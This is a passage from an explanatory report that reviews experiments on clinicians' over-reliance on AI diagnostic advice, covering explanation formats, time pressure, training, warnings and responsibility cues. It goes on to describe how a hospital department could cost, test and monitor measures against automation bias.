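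But expertise doesn't guarantee a benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI and 88.5% with an AI and a heatmap. The small gain from the heatmap could be due to chance, even though the neurosurgeons used the heatmap last, when practice should have helped them. Over-reliance can fall without much change in average accuracy, so this result doesn't contradict the one from Milan. The review rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias.

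### Boxes and known images

A 2024 experiment with 220 American physicians compared two other kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. Some physicians saw a box around the area that supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis. Others saw the X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested disease. Each physician read eight X-rays, and the AI's advice was wrong for two of them. The AI was simulated, and expert radiologists prepared its explanations.

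When the advice was right, physicians were correct in 92.8% of cases with boxes and 85.3% with example images. When it was wrong, they were correct in 23.6% of cases with boxes and 26.1% with example images. The second difference could easily be due to chance, but each person saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could have missed a larger difference.

Physicians with boxes also spent less time considering the advice. The researchers measured "simple trust", meaning reliance on the AI without checking it, by combining this speed with agreement. Simple trust was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The boxes may have helped by leading physicians to accept good advice quickly, in which case they would offer little protection against bad advice. Everyone saw some explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind was better than none.

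Designers could also make checking easier by showing several images with known diagnoses. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested a display that showed the AI's diagnosis with four X-rays from patients whom physicians had diagnosed with the same condition. If the AI suggests a collapsed lung, the user sees four collapsed lungs and can look for the same signs in the new patient's X-ray. The AI's reading of the new X-ray affects the choice of images only through the diagnosis, which the software uses to find them.

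Sixty-nine physicians, including 25 radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays, three with each of four displays. The AI was right on two-thirds of the X-rays.

| Physicians' accuracy | Cases the AI got right | Cases the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four known images | 69% | 27% |

The known images gave the best result when the AI was right, but the standard errors are six or seven points, so the lead over the other AI displays could be due to chance. The known images made no difference when the AI was wrong.

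The physicians did as badly on the X-rays that the AI got wrong as they did on the same kind of case without any AI. These X-rays were probably just harder, though Solomon and colleagues suggest that the physicians trusted the AI too much. Wrong advice did no detectable harm on average, so a better display had little harm to prevent. The display design still needs to be tested on cases that physicians would usually get right alone.

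The display also shows only examples of the AI's suggested diagnosis. A doctor may decide that the new X-ray resembles the four collapsed lungs fairly well without realising that it looks even more like something else. Adding images of the most likely alternative might help, but Solomon and colleagues did not test this.

### Written reasons for radiologists

The format of a language model's explanation may matter as much as whether it gives one. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 American radiologists, who had an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed the diagnosis instead of choosing it from a list.

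The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The plain answer was one diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The ranked list had five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. The third format was one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

| | Plain answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy (first diagnosis) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
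| Radiologists' gain over no AI (percentage points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a faulty explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| Average length (words) | 63 | 209 | 189 |

Radiologists were most accurate when the AI gave step-by-step reasons. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasons helped radiologists judge when to follow the AI and when to overrule it. However, radiologists given these reasons followed the AI's wrong diagnoses almost exactly as often as those given a plain answer. Detailed reasons may therefore improve accuracy without increasing over-reliance, but the results don't show that they reduce it.

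Part of the improvement came from better advice. GPT-4 was correct on 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 for the plain answer and 13 for the first diagnosis on the ranked list. Step-by-step reasons still had an advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in all three formats. They note that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format made the most difference to the AI's answer.

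The most worrying result was that, with the ranked list, radiologists followed the first diagnosis in 80% of the cases where both it and its explanation were wrong. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one appeared further down. Doctors normally consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five may create an illusion of completeness, making people less likely to think of a sixth.

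The 80% is not entirely comparable with the other two figures, because the AI made different mistakes in each format, and some of the wrong diagnoses at the top of the list may have been unusually plausible. The gap is still large enough that a hospital should be cautious about presenting a language model's answers as a ranked list.

It is less clear why written reasons increased over-reliance among Khanna's students but not among these radiologists. The radiologists knew more and could check the reasons against an image. The comparison was also weaker in the radiologists' experiment, because the plain answers averaged 63 words and sometimes repeated parts of the case, while the students' version without reasons gave only a recommendation. An experiment that gave both groups the same cases and formats could show how much expertise matters.

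### Explanations when time is short

An explanation can help someone catch a mistake only if they have time to examine it. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tested explanations under a time limit, though not on clinicians. They asked 302 members of the public to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlighted words that had influenced the AI, and a third saw reasons written by ChatGPT.

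Each participant judged 24 reviews, and the AI was wrong on half of them. For eight of the reviews, a timer counted down 30 seconds, and participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly before it ran out.

Without the time limit, written reasons helped participants correct more of their own mistakes when the AI was right and keep more of their correct answers when it was wrong. With the time limit, participants did both significantly less often, which cancelled out the gains. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision". Highlighted words did not prevent this either, and some made little sense, such as the word "is" as a sign that a review was genuine.

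Participants spent an average of about 20 seconds on each timed review and 30 seconds on the others. They therefore had time to spare, and the sight of the timer probably made them rush. In a hospital, a visible queue might also rush a doctor who has time to spend longer on a case.

There are good reasons not to apply the result directly to medicine. People typically get only about 55% of these reviews right, barely better than guessing, so participants had little knowledge to check the AI's reasons against. ChatGPT also wrote its reasons to fit an answer that other software had already chosen, and could as easily have argued for the opposite answer. Even the benefit without a time limit is uncertain, because when Haduong and Smith analysed all the conditions together, people with explanations kept fewer of their correct answers after wrong advice.

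Reading time could be a bigger obstacle in a hospital than in Spitzer's experiment. At 240 words a minute, the experiment's step-by-step explanations would take about 47 seconds to read, compared with 16 for the plain answers. The emergency clinicians described in the previous section had only 30 seconds to finish deciding about an injured child, so they would have had to skim or ignore such an explanation. If they read only the diagnosis at the top, the reasons could not help them find a mistake, but seeing a long explanation might still reassure them.

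Heatmaps and boxes are much quicker to take in, so they may suit a busy service better. But a quick look can reveal an error only when the explanation is obviously wrong, as when a red patch lies outside the lungs. If the patch covers a plausible area, the clinician still has to examine the scan underneath it. Pesapane and colleagues suggest that some of their radiologists may have resorted to mental shortcuts under time pressure, but their study did not vary the time available.

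No published experiment seems to have compared clinicians with and without explanations under time pressure. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists relied slightly more on the AI during the countdown even with explanations on the screen. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it is unclear whether they limited the increase or made it worse.

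## Training, warnings and responsibility

A hospital can try to make clinicians check an AI's advice more carefully through training, warnings and accountability, rather than by changing what the AI displays.

"Training" can mean four different things:

- Teaching about AI in general covers what the software does well, where it fails and how to question it. The aim is to give clinicians realistic expectations.
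- A warning about automation bias tells clinicians that people tend to follow wrong advice. The aim is to make them watch for this in themselves.
- Practice with real failures lets clinicians work with a system that gets some cases wrong. The aim is to make checking a habit.
- Feedback on a clinician's own errors shows them which wrong advice they followed. The aim is to convince people who, like the clinicians interviewed after the knee experiment, deny that the AI has misled them.

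### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional resources or both. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, their final diagnosis and sensible next steps.

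Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The first group had the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the second.

The harm from reading a wrong recommendation was probably greater than 14 points. If the scores cover all six cases and the errors did no harm in the three unaltered ones, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect the rest, the loss among those who consulted it was roughly:

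14 / (0.5 × 0.7) = 40 percentage points

The 20 hours of training did not remove the harm, but it may have reduced it. Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial did not measure how much untrained physicians would have lost. If they would have lost 25 points instead of 14, for example, the course prevented nearly half of the harm. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the 14 points may be help that the second group missed. Some of the harm may also be the ordinary effect of misinformation from any source.

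Measuring the benefit of the course would require four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either flawed or unaltered advice. This trial's estimate was uncertain by about 5.7 points either way. With 22 physicians in each of the four groups and similar variation, the estimated benefit of training would be uncertain by about √2 × 5.7 ≈ 8 points either way, so a trial of that size could easily miss a useful benefit.

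Two related trials, in which all the physicians had AI training, don't fill this gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025) involved 60 physicians. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) involved 72, who worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1. Three of ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors.

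In the second of these trials, some physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each case, they saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average of three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9) than physicians who saw only the recommendations, so the course had left room for improvement. The trial can't show whether the benchmark result or the traffic light helped, and the traffic light was partly a second opinion from other AIs.

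### Warning people about automation bias

Skitka's experiment with one- and two-person crews, described in the section on second opinions, also compared three kinds of instruction. She told some students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others that they must. A third group also had to check, but first learned that people over-rely on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

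| What students learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 |
| They must check | 3.31 |
| They must check, and how automation bias leads to errors | 2.59 |

Skitka found that teaching students about automation bias cut commission errors by about a third, but found no clear benefit from only giving them a rule to verify the automated instructions, or from showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Similarly, in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, error rates were high even though participants were told to always check the alerts.

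None of the instructions reduced omission errors, probably because people have to remember to look without a prompt when the aid misses an event.

Even the students who had learned about automation bias followed 43% of the wrong instructions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is right if "prevented" means eliminated, but Skitka's result suggests that a good warning can reduce commission errors, at least among students who have just heard it.

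### Practice with a system that fails

A warning describes failures that people may never have seen. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether experiencing failures works better than a warning. Twenty-four engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and recent trends. They also had to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared.

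The researchers warned every student that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly during practice for half of them. For the others, it missed two of the ten practice faults, and after each round the experimenter told them how well they had detected faults. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth.

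Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice the tenth fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. The groups were tiny (the percentages fit eight of ten people and two of eleven), but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the rates were 22% and 18%. The students who had only been warned seem to have learned from one real failure what the others had learned in practice, but in a hospital that failure might harm a patient.

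The practice did not reduce commission errors. The aid's final diagnosis was wrong, and 74% of students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. During practice, the aid had missed faults but had never misdiagnosed one. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system any more closely when the aid reported nothing.

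People therefore seem to learn which part of a system fails without becoming more careful about the rest. If the same is true of clinicians, practising with false marks on mammograms would not make radiologists better at searching unmarked areas. A hospital would need to include both false marks and missed abnormalities in its training.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar simulation with 88 engineering students and again warned everyone that the aid was imperfect. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and gave all of them one at the end. Two of the 44 who had already seen the aid fail followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44. The difference is just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but with only 11 errors, its true size is very uncertain.

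Students who had seen an early failure also checked more. Among students who worked for two hours, those who had seen one looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. They did not take detectably longer to decide, which is encouraging for a busy service.

But checking more does not prevent every error. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the readings that contradicted it, and four of those five could not correctly report what they had just seen. Lyell and colleagues suspected the same problem, "looking but not seeing", in prescribing.

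The simulation also gave students unusually quick feedback, because the repair failed and the alarm stayed red if they accepted a wrong diagnosis. A radiologist may not learn about a missed cancer until the woman's next screening, if at all. Simulated cases could show clinicians the right answer immediately. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), a review of AI in sepsis care, recommends training clinicians on deliberately wrong AI advice. That is a sensible extension of the laboratory results, but the students in those experiments were not clinicians and had no medical knowledge to draw on.

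### An exercise for medical students

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom exercise with 185 second-year medical students who had not yet begun their hospital placements. The students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again.

Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 (29% of those whose accuracy changed) and stayed the same for 94. The students who did worst at first gained most, which is partly to be expected because they had the most room to improve.

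The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Both those whose accuracy improved and those whose accuracy fell gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not appear to distinguish reliably between helpful and harmful influence. But the rating measured only how strong the influence was, so a student whose ranking changed because of the chatbot was right to call it influential whether the change helped or hurt.

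Every student heard the lecture, so this exercise can't show whether the lecture reduced over-reliance, just as the physicians' trial couldn't show whether its course did. The exercise may be more useful for feedback. A teacher can show each of the 26 students where their ranking got worse, and Hayden and colleagues recommend discussing the case with faculty afterwards. A hospital could do the same for its clinicians, using the changed answers that an AI-second workflow records. To find out whether the discussion works, teachers would have to give the students new cases with wrong advice some weeks later and compare them with students who had not had the discussion.

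### Holding people responsible

In Skitka's study, students who felt the aid let them shift responsibility onto it made more errors. This suggests people might check more if they knew they would have to answer for the result.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested the effect of accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights. Imposing accountability made no significant difference to the pilots' performance, but those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers made that comparison after the experiment, and it does not show that feeling accountable causes people to check, since conscientious pilots may do both. Hospital managers would also find it much harder to make staff feel responsible than to assign them responsibility.

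*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports a similar test on 96 licensed hospital physicians, 24 in each of four groups. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from China's medical licensing examination.

Before starting, physicians in three of the groups read a statement about how responsibility was divided between them and the AI's developers. For each case, every physician entered a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. If the two diagnoses differed, the software asked whether they wanted to change theirs. The three groups also saw prompts about responsibility before they gave a final answer. In the group that Liu and Wu call "dynamic", these prompts appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

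| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No statement about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Cues when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference. But with only 24 people in each group, the true effect on accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 10. If the statement did make no difference, this may be because physicians already assume they are responsible for their diagnoses, though the trial did not test this.

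The cues at moments of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, or one extra correct case in eight, with a plausible range of 4 to 21 points. The result (p = 0.004) remains significant after allowing for the six possible comparisons between the groups.

However, this does not show that the cues reduced over-reliance. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice and did not count how often physicians followed wrong advice. Physicians who saw the cues agreed with the AI more and changed their answers more than those in the first two groups. If GPT-5.2 was usually right, the cues may have worked mainly by getting physicians to accept good advice, which reduces under-reliance. That would still help patients, but it could come with more over-reliance.

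The results for the group with equal responsibility complicate that explanation. Those physicians also agreed with the AI more and changed their answers more, yet they scored about ten points below the group with no statement. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Separate results for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong would show whether each group accepted correct or incorrect advice.

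Sharing responsibility seems to have made physicians' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. If the whole gap of 0.383 between confidence and accuracy was overconfidence, they felt about 88% sure while being right half the time. Liu and Wu suggest that the physicians may have left some of the thinking to the AI, but note that their study did not measure this directly.

The gap of 0.040 between confidence and accuracy in the dynamic group looks too small. If a physician had a 70% chance of being right on each case and knew it, their actual score over ten cases would still typically differ from 70% by about 12 points through luck alone. An average gap of four points is therefore surprising if Liu and Wu counted every gap as positive, as they say they did. The gaps of overconfident and underconfident physicians may have cancelled each other out. This problem does not affect the accuracy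 figures.

It is also unclear whether mentioning responsibility mattered. Any message that appears at the moment of disagreement could prompt a second look. Researchers could test this by showing another group a neutral message, such as "Your diagnosis differs from the AI's", at the same point.

The cues also can't work in an AI-first workflow, because the physician must record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. And they do not appear when the physician and the AI make the same mistake.

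### Whether the effects last when time is short

None of these experiments tested the same training or cue under both light and heavy time pressure. Some did keep participants busy, and they differ in how long participants had to retain the lesson.

| Measure | Participants | Time from lesson to test | Other demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching about automation bias (Skitka) | Students | Same session | Steering, and watching a map and gauges |
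| Practice with missed faults (Bahner and colleagues) | Engineering students | Same day | Two side tasks |
| An early wrong diagnosis (Reichenbach and colleagues) | Engineering students | 30 minutes or two hours | Two side tasks |
| Responsibility cues (Liu and Wu) | Physicians | None, as cues appeared during the case | None added |

The three laboratory measures reduced some errors even though the students were multitasking, so a moderate load does not eliminate the benefit. But the load was steady, and nobody faced a growing queue. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and both groups had the same limit, so the trial does not show how time pressure affects trained physicians.

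The benefit may also fade quickly. Reichenbach and colleagues emphasise that students who had seen an early failure kept checking thoroughly for two hours, even after their trust in the aid had largely recovered. Their counts of actual errors are less reassuring:

| Time working with the aid | Followed the final wrong diagnosis, with an early failure | Without an early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
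| Two hours | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the students who worked for half an hour. This gives little support for the idea that one bad experience protects people for long, although the numbers are too small to prove that the effect faded. A hospital would need the effect to last for months, through thousands of correct answers from the AI.

A warning may also work less well on a busy shift because a rule such as "always check the AI" helps only if the clinician remembers it at the right moment, and remembering takes attention that other tasks need. A habit should need less attention than a rule, so practice with failures might hold up better than a lecture. This is an inference from how attention works, and none of these experiments tested it on clinicians. Practice could also hold up worse, because hurried clinicians might open the evidence out of habit without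 taking it in, as four of Reichenbach's students did.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, presented three case studies from outside medicine in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024). It concluded that organisations can reduce automation bias but that mishaps remain possible, especially when users are under stress.

Responsibility cues avoid the memory problem because they appear when the clinician needs them, but a heavy caseload can trigger many of them. A physician who sees 50 patients in a shift and disagrees with the AI about 15 of them would get 15 cues, and Liu and Wu acknowledge that alert fatigue could weaken the cues' effect over time. The physicians in their study saw at most ten cases each, too few for alert fatigue to show.

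## Choosing a measure for a busy service and testing it under load

Nobody has yet shown which measure best protects busy clinicians from wrong AI advice, so a department that has to choose one must do some of the testing itself. It can work in this order:

1. Find where wrong advice does the most harm.
2. Measure how often clinicians follow it now.
3. Work out what each measure costs in clinician time.
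4. Decide which cases to use it on.
5. Test it at a realistic volume of work.
6. Monitor it once it is in use.

### Where wrong advice does the most harm

The harm from over-reliance depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often staff follow its wrong advice, how many of the resulting mistakes somebody catches later, and how the rest affect patients.

Suppose an emergency department uses AI to read wrist X-rays and to suggest drug doses. The AI misreads ten of 200 X-rays a week, and doctors follow five of those errors. A radiologist rereads every X-ray the next morning and catches four of the five. The dosing software is wrong for two of 40 patients a week, doctors follow one of those errors, and nobody checks the dose again. Each system therefore leaves one uncaught mistake a week. But a missed wrist fracture usually means late treatment, while a large overdose can kill, so the department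 should first reduce over-reliance on the dosing software.

The choice of measure also depends on whether the harm comes from commission or omission errors. Skitka's warning about automation bias reduced only commission errors, and a prompt that appears when the clinician and the AI disagree can't help when both miss a cancer.

### Measuring the baseline

A department can use biopsies, operations and final diagnoses to find the AI's real errors in its archive. Clinicians who have not seen these cases then read them in the usual workflow, mixed with cases the AI got right. If the decisions were independent, about 100 decisions made with wrong AI advice would give the over-reliance rate to within roughly ten percentage points.

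Some clinicians should read the same cases without AI. If they do as badly as those using it, the cases are difficult, and a measure against over-reliance won't help much. If clinicians using AI follow only 5% of its wrong advice, the department may do better to spend its time on something else.

### The price of an avoided error

A department can compare measures by working out how much clinician time each one takes to prevent one error:

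minutes per error avoided = extra seconds per case / (60 × AI error rate × fall in over-reliance)

The following costing is only an illustration, because it borrows its figures from members of the public solving puzzles about sick aliens. Under time pressure, recording an answer before seeing the AI's (AI-second) cut their over-reliance from 59% to 44% and added 14 seconds per puzzle. Applied to 100 medical cases, those figures give:

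| | All 100 cases, AI wrong in 10 | All 100 cases, AI wrong in 2 | Only 20 hard cases, with 5 of the 10 AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time | 23 minutes | 23 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Errors avoided | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Time per error avoided | 16 minutes | 78 minutes | 6 minutes |

When the AI is more accurate, clinicians spend more time for each error they avoid, because they spend the extra seconds on every case and fewer cases contain an error to catch.

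The 16-minute estimate is very uncertain. The true fall in over-reliance could plausibly be between about 3 and 27 percentage points, which would put the estimate between roughly 9 and 78 minutes. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, AI-second cut over-reliance under time pressure from 56% to 42% and took 17 seconds longer, which gives about 20 minutes.

The time estimate also ignores under-reliance. If AI-second leads clinicians to reject an extra 1% of the AI's 90 right answers, they lose 0.9 correct decisions. The net gain falls from 1.5 to 0.6, and the time spent per additional correct decision rises to 39 minutes. With an AI that is wrong in only 2% of cases, rejecting an extra 0.3% of its right answers would cancel the benefit. A department therefore needs to measure how often clinicians reject right advice at least as carefully as how often they accept wrong advice.

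For a clinician who sees 5,000 patients a year, two hours of annual training comes to about 1.4 seconds per patient, a tenth of the time AI-second takes. Training would have to lower over-reliance by only 1.5 points to match AI-second's reduction per second spent. But the effect would have to last all year, and none of the training experiments followed people for nearly that long.

### Why seconds matter more when a service is full

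Extra seconds cost more in a department that has little spare time. Suppose one doctor sees patients who arrive at random, spends an average of five minutes on each and is busy 90% of the time. The standard formula for a simple queue is:

average wait = (share of time busy / share of time free) × average time per patient

Adding 14 seconds per patient raises the doctor's busy time from 90% to about 94%, and the average wait from 45 minutes to about 85 minutes. Real waits would probably grow less, because colleagues can help and doctors speed up when the waiting room fills. But speeding up could also make doctors skip the new step.

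AHRQ points out that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce the burden on clinicians, who may then check its output less carefully to get that benefit. A department should therefore find out how much time the AI saves before adding a measure. If the AI saves 10 seconds per case and the measure takes 14, clinicians have less time than they had without the AI.

### Choosing which cases get the extra step

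Using the measure only on hard cases cut the time spent per error to six minutes, but only because those 20 cases contained half of the AI's errors. If the department had picked 20 cases at random, they would have contained about two errors, and the time per error would have gone back up to 16 minutes.

The archive used for the baseline can show where the AI's errors cluster, which may be in children, patients with metal implants or scans from one machine. A rule based on such groups is better than one based only on the AI's confidence, because the latter misses the errors the AI makes confidently. The department should check the rule on a second set of cases, because some clusters in the first set will be due to chance.

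Switching between workflows may itself increase over-reliance. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, some participants got a random mixture of AI-first, AI-second and unaided puzzles. Under time pressure, they followed 65% of the bad recommendations, compared with 56% for people who always worked AI-first and 42% for those who always worked AI-second. In the second experiment, people given the mixture over-relied less than the AI-first group under time pressure. Because these results conflict, a department that wants to use AI-second for only some cases should test that exact arrangement.

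### A test at realistic volume

A sound test compares clinicians with and without the measure, at both normal and high load. That makes four groups of decisions. The results might look like this:

| Over-reliance | Normal load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Without the measure | 40% | 55% |
| With the measure | 25% | 50% |
| Benefit | 15 points | 5 points |

In this invented example, the measure works well on a quiet day but loses two-thirds of its benefit on a busy one, which a test only at normal load would not have shown.

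The test should use simulation, with archived cases and known AI errors. High load should resemble the department's own busy shifts, with a visible queue, phone calls and hours-long sessions. A countdown on each case would prevent clinicians from deciding which cases deserve more time. The department can set the case volume from its records, for example by matching the busiest tenth of last year's shifts.

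Every case should appear in all four conditions, with different clinicians, so that no condition gets the easier cases. Most of the AI's advice should be right, so that the department can measure under-reliance too. Starting with correct advice also helps, because people who see an AI fail immediately may distrust it for the rest of the session. For this reason, Swaroop and colleagues made sure that the first two recommendations were the best ones. A clinician who has used a good system for a year will have seen far more correct advice, so a longer run of it at the start would be more realistic.

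Clinicians may also carry habits from one condition into the next, as participants in the first alien experiment did after working with timers. A department with few clinicians may need each of them to work at both loads. If so, it should separate the sessions by some weeks and vary which load comes first.

A fifth and sixth group, working without AI at each load, would show how many extra mistakes come from hurrying alone.

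### How many cases the test needs

Finding out whether the benefit shrinks under load takes a surprisingly large number of cases. The department has to estimate four rates, and the uncertainty in all four adds up. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the benefit, with over-reliance rates near 50%. The number of decisions on wrong advice in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.10² ≈ 780

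The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detecting a real change. The rest is the combined variance of the four rates, divided by the square of the change.

Four groups of 780 decisions on wrong advice add up to about 3,100. If the AI is wrong in a fifth of the test cases, clinicians would have to read nearly 16,000 cases altogether. If 40 clinicians shared them and took two minutes per case, each would need about 13 hours.

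Even this is optimistic, because it treats every decision as independent. A clinician who follows one piece of wrong advice is more likely than average to follow the next. If each clinician works in only one group and makes 20 decisions on wrong advice, and the correlation between those decisions is 0.05, the number needed rises by a factor of:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

Each group would then need about 1,500 decisions. Having the same clinicians work in several groups reduces this number, because each clinician is compared with themselves, but their habits could again carry over from one group to the next.

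Few departments could run a test this large alone. With 100 decisions in each group, the estimated change in benefit would be uncertain by about 20 points either way. A department that found no significant change in a test that small might conclude that the measure still works under load, when the measure could easily have lost most of its effect.

A department that is busy nearly every day can ask the easier question of whether the measure reduces over-reliance at high load, which takes two groups instead of four. Detecting a 10-point reduction requires about 390 decisions per group, and the total is a quarter of what the four-group test needs. For a reduction as large as the one in the alien puzzles, about 170 per group would be enough, before allowing for repeated decisions by the same clinician. Several hospitals that use the same software could pool their results to answer the harder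 question.

### Planting errors in live care

Researchers can plant errors freely in a simulation because no patient depends on the answers. Doing the same in real care could harm a patient, because the hospital would be showing a clinician advice it knows is wrong and relying on the clinician to notice, when the reason for the test is that clinicians often don't. Planning for someone to step in before the patient is hurt doesn't solve this, since that person may be busy too.

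A safer option is to slip archived cases with known AI errors into the ordinary worklist. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The original patient has already had treatment, so a wrong answer can't affect their care. However, the test cases take time from patients who are waiting, and a clinician might phone a colleague or book a scan for someone who doesn't need it. The software should therefore reveal each test case as soon as the clinician answers, and the department should stop adding them when the queue gets long. This means the department can't test clinicians this way during the busiest hours, so it still needs simulation.

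Staff should know that test cases will appear and whether managers will see individual results, but not which cases are tests. An ethics committee should approve the plan.

A hospital can also test a measure in live care without planting errors, by switching the measure on and off in randomly chosen weeks and counting the errors the AI makes on its own. This is reasonable when nobody knows which arrangement is safer. But these errors are rare, so the test will take a long time, and staff must correct a patient's care once they discover that the AI was wrong.

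### Monitoring the measure in use

The simplest thing to monitor is how often clinicians agree with the AI, broken down by hour and by number of cases waiting. A rise at busy times could be a warning of over-reliance, but it can be very small even when the problem is large.

Suppose clinicians follow 95% of the AI's right answers, and their over-reliance, the share of its wrong answers they follow, rises from 50% in quiet hours to 70% in busy ones. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, overall agreement rises only from 90.5% to 92.5%. If it is wrong in 2%, agreement rises from 94.1% to 94.5%. A department would hardly notice either change, and a slightly easier mix of patients could have the same effect.

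Audits of individual cases reveal more. Casu (2026), in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, recommends regularly reviewing cases where the clinician and the AI disagreed, to see which overruled the other and which was right. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, similarly advises radiologists to write a one-line note whenever they overrule the AI or it overrules them.

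Reviewing disagreements works well in an AI-second workflow, because the software stores the clinician's first answer. In an AI-first workflow, it misses the errors the department is looking for, because a radiologist who follows a wrong answer from the start agrees with the AI. The department must therefore audit some agreements too. A random sample is inefficient because it contains few of these errors. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and clinicians follow it in half of those, 200 audited agreements would include only about two errors. It is better to start with patients whose later biopsy, scan or return visit contradicted the original report.

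Reading time is useful mainly alongside these audits. Faster reading may mean that the AI is helping or that clinicians have stopped checking. They probably aren't checking if they miss many of the AI's errors and spend no longer on cases it got wrong than on similar cases it got right. Pesapane advises radiologists to notice when they read faster, but also writes that automation bias is "invisible from the inside". Software logs are therefore likely to be more reliable than self-observation.

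A forced first answer can turn into a reflex click. The department should look for:

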